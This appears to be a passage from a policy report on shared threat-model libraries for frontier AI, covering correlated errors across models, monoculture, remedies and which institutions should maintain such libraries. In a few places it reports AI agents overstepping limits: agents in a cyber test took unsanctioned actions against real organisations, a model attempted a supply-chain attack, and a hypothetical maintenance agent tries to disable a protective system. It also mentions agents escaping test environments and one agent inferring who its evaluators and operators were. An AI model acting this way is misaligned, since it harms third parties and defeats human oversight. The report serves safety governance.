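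The students had made similar mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all appeared in programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them.

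Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support the original finding. They gave the same task to AI coding tools from several companies and obtained 48 programs that passed an entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs took the same shortcut in geometry.

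Writing the programs separately still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined them in groups of three and let the majority decide, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that, across 224 programming problems, votes among five AI-written programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same AI model had written all the programs, the figure was below 30%.

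Developers could not rely on measurements of their own independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when failures must be extremely rare. In the example above, a researcher would need a list of about 3,000 known dangers to expect to find one that all five developers had missed (1 ÷ 0.00032 = 3,125), and nobody has such a list.

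Threat modelling is also more open-ended than writing a small program, so teams have more room to differ. But AI developers hire from the same small group of specialists, read the same reports and answer to the same regulators, so their blind spots probably overlap a good deal even without a shared library of threat models. If so, another similar team would find few dangers the others had missed, while someone from outside the field, such as a hospital scanner technician, might find many.

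### A better tool that makes the group worse off

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a disaster, and even when the algorithm is better than what each user had before.

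Their model concerns two firms that hire one person each, in random order. As an invented example, suppose one of many candidates is outstanding. Each firm's own ranking puts this person first 40% of the time. A shared algorithm puts the person first 50% of the time and second another 12%. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list, so one of them hires the outstanding candidate 62% of the time. If each firm uses its own ranking and the two rankings err independently, the figure is at least 64% (1 − 0.6²). Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both use it and end up slightly worse off than if both had used their own rankings.

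The result doesn't apply directly to threat models, because two developers can use the same one without competing for it, though the incentive does carry over. Adopting the library in the first example cuts a developer's own chance of overlooking a danger from 0.2 to 0.05, so each developer has good reason to adopt it. But if all five then stop searching for themselves, they can no longer pool independent findings, which would have cut the chance of overlooking a danger to 0.00032.

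Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that people's errors, like those of algorithms, are unlikely to be independent. In their simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms chose best when they shared one ranking that averaged many independent estimates, slightly less well when each firm used only its own estimate, and worst when all relied on a single ordinary estimate. A shared threat library can thus be better than separate work if it combines the findings of developers who searched independently. But Hedden and Raghavan concede that this approach may be impractical, since somebody has to pay for all the estimates. An AI developer would be tempted to wait for its rivals' findings and skip its own search.

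The objection they consider perhaps the most compelling is that a shared system explores too little. If everyone sees the same early evidence, a run of bad luck can make them all give up on a good option, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Similarly, a threat library might rate attacks through service companies as unlikely because it has few recorded cases. If every developer then tests only for attacks that use stolen passwords, nobody finds out how much AI models help with attacks through service companies.

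*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk. This result is less reassuring for AI threats, where a single omission could be catastrophic even if the average loss is small.

### AI models as a hidden common source

Developers that write separate threat models may still ask similar AI models for help. It is unclear how much frontier developers do this, but other organizations do. Okta, which sells login software, has begun using Anthropic's Claude in its threat modelling. SaferAI relied on simulated experts for most of its risk models, although *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones.

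Different companies' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the paper also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across different companies and designs. As models improve, using a second company's model may therefore give developers less protection against shared mistakes.

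Forecasts are closer to threat modelling than exam questions are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. For a simple average, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones:

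3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

The measure overstates how alike the models are, because two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance will always err in the same direction, even if they share no misconception. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, but the test was too small to rule that out.

*Pluralis v0.1* (2026) describes a blind spot shared by three leading models. Given a picture of camphor cubes, which are poisonous, and the question "Can I eat this?" in Tamil, all three mistook the cubes for sugar. A company that had checked one model's answer against the other two would have become more confident in a dangerous mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

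The problem grows if a developer uses similar models at several stages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how one model can introduce a flaw into software, a second fail to defend against it and a third fail to test for it, because all three share the same gap. For a threat model, the corresponding stages would be writing the scenarios, designing the tests and reviewing the results.

Asking one model to play several experts is a poor substitute for asking different people. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had AI models estimate cyber risks while playing specialists such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. First answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points when the same model played different specialists, and by 4.8 points when different models played the same specialist. After a round of discussion, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points.

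Human reviewers may not notice a poor draft. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* criticises an AI-written threat model that mixed up targets, methods of attack and consequences, but could still convince a non-expert. The post adds that such output suits companies that treat threat modelling as a compliance checkbox. A library written by specialists would at least give those companies better threat models to copy.

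AI models can still be useful if developers collect their answers instead of counting votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it is hard to know which one. This is less of a problem in threat modelling than in a law exam, because testers can often try a suggested attack on a simulated network. A library should therefore accept a scenario from a single contributor if a test supports it, rather than admit only scenarios that most contributors thought of.

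### Five remedies

Several of the cases contain a partial trial of some remedy, though none was a clean experiment.

| Remedy | Nearest trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A common minimum plus each developer's own scenarios | The EU Code names four risks and requires a search for others | Too early to judge |
| Rival scenario sets | European banks use their own models, but with one common scenario | Protects against a faulty model, but not a badly chosen scenario |
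| Prizes for omissions | The MIT repository's unpaid public form | 9 of 78 suggested documents accepted in 2025 |
| Secret variants | The Fed kept many details of its models from banks | Tested banks still became more alike, and the Fed gave up the secrecy in 2026 |
| Expiry dates | Economists re-estimated the Fannie Mae model every quarter, in hindsight | Errors during the housing crash halved |

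The most promising remedy is a common minimum that developers supplement with their own scenarios, because it keeps a minimum standard for weak developers and lets strong ones correct the shared library. Suppose the library omits a danger with probability 0.05, and any danger it omits is so hard to spot that each of five developers overlooks it with probability 0.9. If the developers share what they find, the chance that all remain unprepared falls from 5% to 3% (0.05 × 0.9⁵). This gain is modest, but it rests on a pessimistic assumption and would be much larger if the developers' errors were less correlated.

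Developers should write their own scenarios before they read the library's latest version, just as SaferAI's experts gave their first estimates alone. This remedy's main weakness is that companies may not really search. No framework scored above 10% for its commitment to look for unidentified kinds of risk, and a legal duty to look can produce a paragraph of vague text. A regulator could instead require each developer to submit a few tested scenarios that the library lacks.

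Rival scenario libraries would help most where experts disagree. In an earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz compare with their own results, two panels of human experts estimated how much AI would help people write malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Developers using a library based on only one panel would not have seen this disagreement. If two libraries each omitted a danger with probability 0.05 and erred independently, a developer that used both would overlook it with probability 0.0025. But the libraries would need different authors, data and AI models to get close to that figure, and they would compete for the same few experts. Climate supervisors have already faced this problem, because one researcher co-wrote the studies behind both the old and the new damage estimates.

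The cases show little about what prize money would add. In the climate case, a critic with a financial motive seems to have missed the Uzbek error, even though anyone could have checked the published data. A prize for finding omissions from a secret library would therefore attract few useful entries unless outsiders with clearance could read it. The organisers would also need a rule for what counts as an omission. Requiring a confidential demonstration on a simulated network would be better than a vote by the people who wrote the library.

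Secret variants make it harder to train a model for the published test, and giving each developer different variants could also find more faults. Knight and Leveson gave each program its own set of 200 entry tests, so that one common set would not remove the same faults from every program. Suppose several developers' models share a weakness that appears in 1% of the possible variants of a scenario. If five developers all run the same 20 variants, they have an 18% chance of finding it (1 − 0.99²⁰). If each runs a different 20 and they share the results, the chance is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Using different variants would make results somewhat harder to compare, so some should be common to all developers. But if every variant begins with a stolen password, none of them will reveal the route through the scanner company.

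Expiry dates have the best evidence behind them, and AI tests need them more than mortgage models did. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quoted Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In its first risk report under its current policy, Anthropic said it expected to publish a new report every three to six months. That also seems a sensible lifetime for a capability test, after which a developer should no longer be able to cite it as evidence that a model is safe.

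AI models could make the updates take less effort. When Lorenz and Fritz gave a panel simulated by an AI model newer observations of ice sheets, its typical estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise fell by 11–28%, without the experts having to be brought back together. Such a panel would still have the AI model's blind spots, however often it was rerun. Updates can also introduce errors, as happened with the retracted climate estimate, so a library should keep its previous version available for some time after each update.

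## Who should write and maintain a shared library

An expiry date on a capability test is of little use unless someone is responsible for replacing the test. Nobody yet has that responsibility for frontier AI threat models. The main candidates are an industry body, a national government institute, an international network of such institutes, a formal standards body, and a university or non-profit. Older industries have faced a similar choice and usually split the work among several bodies.

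### How five industries divide the work

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares five industries that use risk models. Most of the co-authors work at SaferAI, which builds such models and so has an interest in their wider use.

| Industry | Who writes the rules | What the modellers do | What counts as safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The IAEA sets standards, and national regulators make analysis compulsory | Study a few severe accidents in depth, and thousands of other chains of failures | Fixed limits, such as a maximum fuel temperature, plus an estimated chance of core damage |
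| Aviation | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Look for hazards and estimate how likely and severe they are | Risks as low as reasonably practicable, plus absolute rules: an aircraft must still climb if an engine fails during take-off |
| Cybersecurity | Mostly voluntary frameworks | Score known flaws or estimate losses in money | Companies decide, under pressure from insurers for better figures |
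| Finance | The Basel Committee sets principles, and national supervisors require tests | Estimate the chance of large losses | Each institution's stated appetite for risk, with stress tests as a backstop |
| US Navy submarines | The Navy | Collect evidence that others can verify, such as tests of hull strength | Fixed requirements; estimated probabilities don't count |

In nuclear power and banking, an international body describes the method and a national authority chooses which attackers or recession to plan for. The consequences are then worked out for each plant or bank. The submarine programme also separates design, control of materials, and construction and testing, so that people outside each task can check it. An AI company usually writes the threat model, designs the test and judges the result itself.

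For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. They offer this as one option and leave the choice of institutions to policymakers. The proposal doesn't make anyone responsible for maintaining shared scenarios. Without them, auditors would have to judge a dozen versions of the hospital attack, and regulators would have to compare a dozen incompatible figures with one tolerance.

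The paper also explains why no author could write a complete library. Engineers can list the worst accidents in a reactor because they know the physics. No one can make such a list for AI models, because the models have too many uses and can find ways around rules, and because nobody can directly test a catastrophic loss of control. Whoever writes a library therefore has to be good at adding entries as well as writing the first edition.

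### Five candidate authors

A rough rating of the candidates looks like this:

| Candidate | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed | Secret material | Funding | Legitimacy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Very good on misuse of members' models | Poor | Fair | Company secrets only | Good while members pay | Poor |
| National institute | Good if companies cooperate | Good towards companies, poor towards ministers | Good | Very good | Depends on one government | Fair at best |
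| International network | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor | Depends on several governments | Good among members |
| Standards body | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good | Very good |
| University or non-profit | Poor to fair | Good if no funder dominates | Good | Usually poor | Poor | Fair |

The best argument for an industry body is that developers see misuse of their models before anyone else does. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI wants to refine shared threat models through the Frontier Model Forum. But the Forum's members would then write the list of attacks that regulators use to judge their models, and American nuclear operators showed that an industry can get weapons removed from such a list. The Forum has also not been especially fast, publishing its first report on applying frameworks to a single kind of risk in February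 2026, more than two and a half years after its founding.

Outsiders may also distrust a library that the largest companies control. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It notes that some competitors, campaigners and governments have pushed back against these companies' calls for regulation.

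A national institute can draw on intelligence that companies and universities lack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in October 2024 that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into their tests. A national institute can also work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. By 28 September it had published an evaluation of how often models attempt unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, and in October it examined why the model Mythos 5 had tried one in the original incident. The neglected route into the hospital also runs through a supplier, the company that services its scanners. An institute that can turn an incident into a test this quickly could fill such a gap within months.

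The British institute's main weakness is its access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share them and relies on their goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts this missing power second in its list of ten gaps. Relying on companies' goodwill gives the institute a reason to avoid scenarios that would embarrass them. A new government could also change the institute's priorities, as Britain's did in 2025.

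OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to be the US government's primary institution for frontier AI safety, according to MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026).

An international network would have more legitimacy abroad. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU, including Kenya, Japan and the United States but not China. The network began in 2024 and finished its first guidance document in July 2026. The document covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities, and run tests. Threat models are not among these topics, though an evaluator can hardly choose an objective without one.

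Ten members would also find it hard to exchange intelligence about weapons or each other's hackers. The network seems better suited to agreeing on a format, so that Singapore can use a British hospital scenario. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, supports international work of this kind, calling for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and common protocols for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead.

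Formal standards bodies have wide legitimacy, and laws already refer to their work. But existing standards are mostly too general for frontier AI, and *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an analysis published by the University of Oxford, finds that they also change too slowly. It argues for combining the rigour of these standards with the more specific content of companies' frameworks. A standards body could reasonably maintain the common template, because fields such as "actor" and "risk baseline" should change little from year to year, but it would be a poor choice for maintaining scenarios that might need revision every few months.

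A non-profit can move faster, and MIT's repository and MITRE's ATLAS show that outsiders will contribute to a library run by one. The most ambitious recent plan of this kind is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which more than 120 technology organisations in an Nvidia-led alliance announced on 4 August 2026. Under the draft described in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and analysts would turn the reports into guidance. The Exchange might also publish reusable tests, detection rules and instructions for responding to incidents. Its governance would represent the whole industry, and no single vendor could control its findings.

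None of the draft's principles mentions threat models, but the Exchange would collect some of the best material for them. One security specialist quoted by Muncaster expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. If a hospital's maintenance agent tried to switch off a protective system and a colleague stopped it in time, other hospitals would want to know. However, the Exchange would depend on companies' willingness to report, and the Nvidia alliance would need to show that it is independent.

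No candidate is suited to all of the work, so it should probably be divided. National institutes could write the scenarios that require intelligence or dangerous details, and a non-profit could maintain the public entries and collect corrections. The international network could agree on the format, and elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that an aide to the Democrats on the US Senate Commerce Committee suggested a similar division for testing. Tests of whether a model helps with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might be well placed to check whether agents deceive their operators.

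Under this arrangement, the four kinds of organisation can blame one another for a missing scenario. One of them, most naturally a national institute, would need to be responsible for checking the whole library for gaps.

### What governments and companies have begun

The UK institute has begun to develop common practices, though not a library. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) sets out which technical practices and controls the institute considers most urgent and how it will develop them with companies. It says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute does not seek to impose requirements, but the resulting practices could later inform formal standards. Controlling a model during training requires some account of what it might do, so this work could lead to shared threat models even if that is not its stated aim.

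In the United States, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to a November explanation by the law firm Arnold & Porter. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord leaves room for later legislation, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

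Reuters reported in December that the companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. These terms establish who checks a company's work but don't specify any attacks the auditors should consider. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedure for assessing cyber risk without checking whether the procedure covers hospital suppliers.

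A less prominent American document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), comes closer to a library entry. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it jointly. It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. The actions of the hospital's maintenance agent fit this definition well. The document contains no scenario with steps or probabilities, but it has a version number, 1.0, and at least one of the agencies behind it has access to secret information.

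Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft unrelated to the Nvidia alliance's Exchange, would place government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

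The FRONTIER Act names several kinds of catastrophic harm, but the main provisions of the three proposals concern who tests a model and who can block it. They don't provide for a shared library. A regulator that can block a model would still have to explain what it fears the model could do, and these explanations might gradually form a shared library.

Under Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October, NIST would set common standards and update them as risks change, Roll Call reports. The government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. The framework names loss of control and agents that escape from test environments, but it is a set of principles without legislative text, and it doesn't specify whether NIST would write scenarios or only rules for managing risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the anonymous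 proposal for federal hazard levels, would go further by having several agencies grade the dangers together.

In several documents, OpenAI has called for more uniform rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asks for harmonized legal frameworks and durable institutions. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* specifies that the frameworks should cover transparency and accountability, and that public institutions should evaluate models before release. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports the Appia project, which is meant to give national and international institutions a shared technical language. On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future* added a starting point for common safety standards.

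Under harmonized reporting rules, companies would still write the threat models, and OpenAI plans to refine shared ones through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If governments adopted both ideas, they would set the reporting rules while the industry described the dangers, which would give companies considerable influence over what the rules require in practice.

### The vulnerability catalogue that almost lost its funding

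The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme is a precedent for a shared library that many organisations depend on. Since 1999 it has assigned numbers to publicly known software flaws, so that a hospital, its scanner supplier and a security company can be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE runs the programme, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA pays for it.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. By then some board members had announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to end the programme's dependence on a single government. A public security centre in Luxembourg started a decentralised system for numbering vulnerabilities. In May the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database, which it had been preparing since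 before the contract nearly expired. In September CISA published *CVE Quality for a Cyber Era*, which argued that the programme should remain a public good and promised to consider more varied funding.

The scare did little direct damage because the numbering never stopped. The more lasting risk was that several organisations would start to number the same flaws separately, and every hospital would have to match one set of numbers to another. A threat library could split into competing versions more easily, because governments already disagree about which AI dangers matter. It should have at least two funders from different countries and enough money in reserve for a year's work.

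Regular funding is also no guarantee that anyone keeps the entries useful. In February 2024 NIST largely stopped adding severity scores and other details to new CVE entries in its own database, and thousands of flaws piled up without analysis. NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. A threat library could fall behind in the same way. Suppose it holds 60 scenarios and its maintainers renew each one twice a year. At SaferAI's estimate of $10,000 per expert assessment, that costs $1.2 million a year:

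60 × 2 × $10,000 = $1.2 million

A few frontier developers could easily pay this. But with nine experts on each panel, as in SaferAI's ransomware study, the library's maintainers would have to fill 1,080 places a year from a small group of specialists. It would be better to give every entry a brief check and convene a panel only when something important has changed.

The maintainers should decide in advance which changes trigger a revision. These should include a real attack by a route that the scenario omits, a test that the leading models complete in full, and a large change in a key number. For example, AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If an entry assumes that withholding a model's dangerous abilities delays the hospital gang by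 ten months, hospitals may now have as little as four months to prepare.

Each entry also needs a permanent number and a dated version. A developer could then report that it tested its model against version 3 of the hospital scenario, and a reader could see that version 4 had since added the scanner company. A CVE number stays the same when its description changes, which helps people find a flaw but would confuse anyone comparing test results.

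The CVE programme is a better example of how to handle corrections. Hundreds of organisations can issue CVE numbers, anyone can challenge an entry, and an entry can carry a "disputed" label while the disagreement continues. Such a label would have helped the central banks that used the retracted climate estimate, since the NGFS took nine months to warn them. A threat library could add the label within days of a credible challenge, before its experts decide who is right. It would also need to discourage companies from disputing every inconvenient scenario, for instance by requiring them to submit evidence.

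Finally, the library's maintainers have to retire old entries without deleting them. When the CVE programme rejects an entry, the number stays in the catalogue so that nobody reuses it and anyone who looks it up can see what happened to it. A retired threat scenario should likewise stay readable, with the reason for its retirement. Hospitals may have closed a route that attackers used in 2024, but other targets may still be vulnerable, and developers should be able to find the old scenario when gangs use that route again.

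### Competition law, liability and confidential entries

Meserole wants clearer antitrust guidance for developers, and cybersecurity offers a helpful precedent. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical details of attacks differ from prices and business plans. By this reasoning, a description of how a gang enters a hospital network seems safe to share. An agreement among rivals to delay any model that helps the gang is legally riskier, because it restricts what they sell. This is another reason for a government, rather than the library's members, to decide which results should prevent a release.

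A shared library would raise the question of whether developers that follow it should be protected from lawsuits. It could give judges a common standard, which they now lack, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. But full immunity for companies that follow the library would remove much of their reason to look for threats it omits.

An American court dealt with a similar problem in the 1932 case of the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Few tugs carried receivers at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By that reasoning, a developer that tested only the library's scenarios could still be negligent if it knew about the route through the scanner company. Legislators could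 have courts treat use of the library as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence. They might also need to protect whoever writes the library from lawsuits, since a small non-profit could not survive being sued over every attack it failed to predict.

Some entries will have to stay secret. In an article that AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators explain the purpose and method of their tests but withhold sensitive details, such as test data on weapons and cyberattacks. In the hospital scenario, the library could publish the gang's size, budget and goal but keep its route through the network secret.

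The maintainers would also have to keep the secret details from the AI models being tested, which could otherwise prepare for a scenario or recognise it. Hiding these details from models may be harder than hiding them from people. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent confined to a test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.
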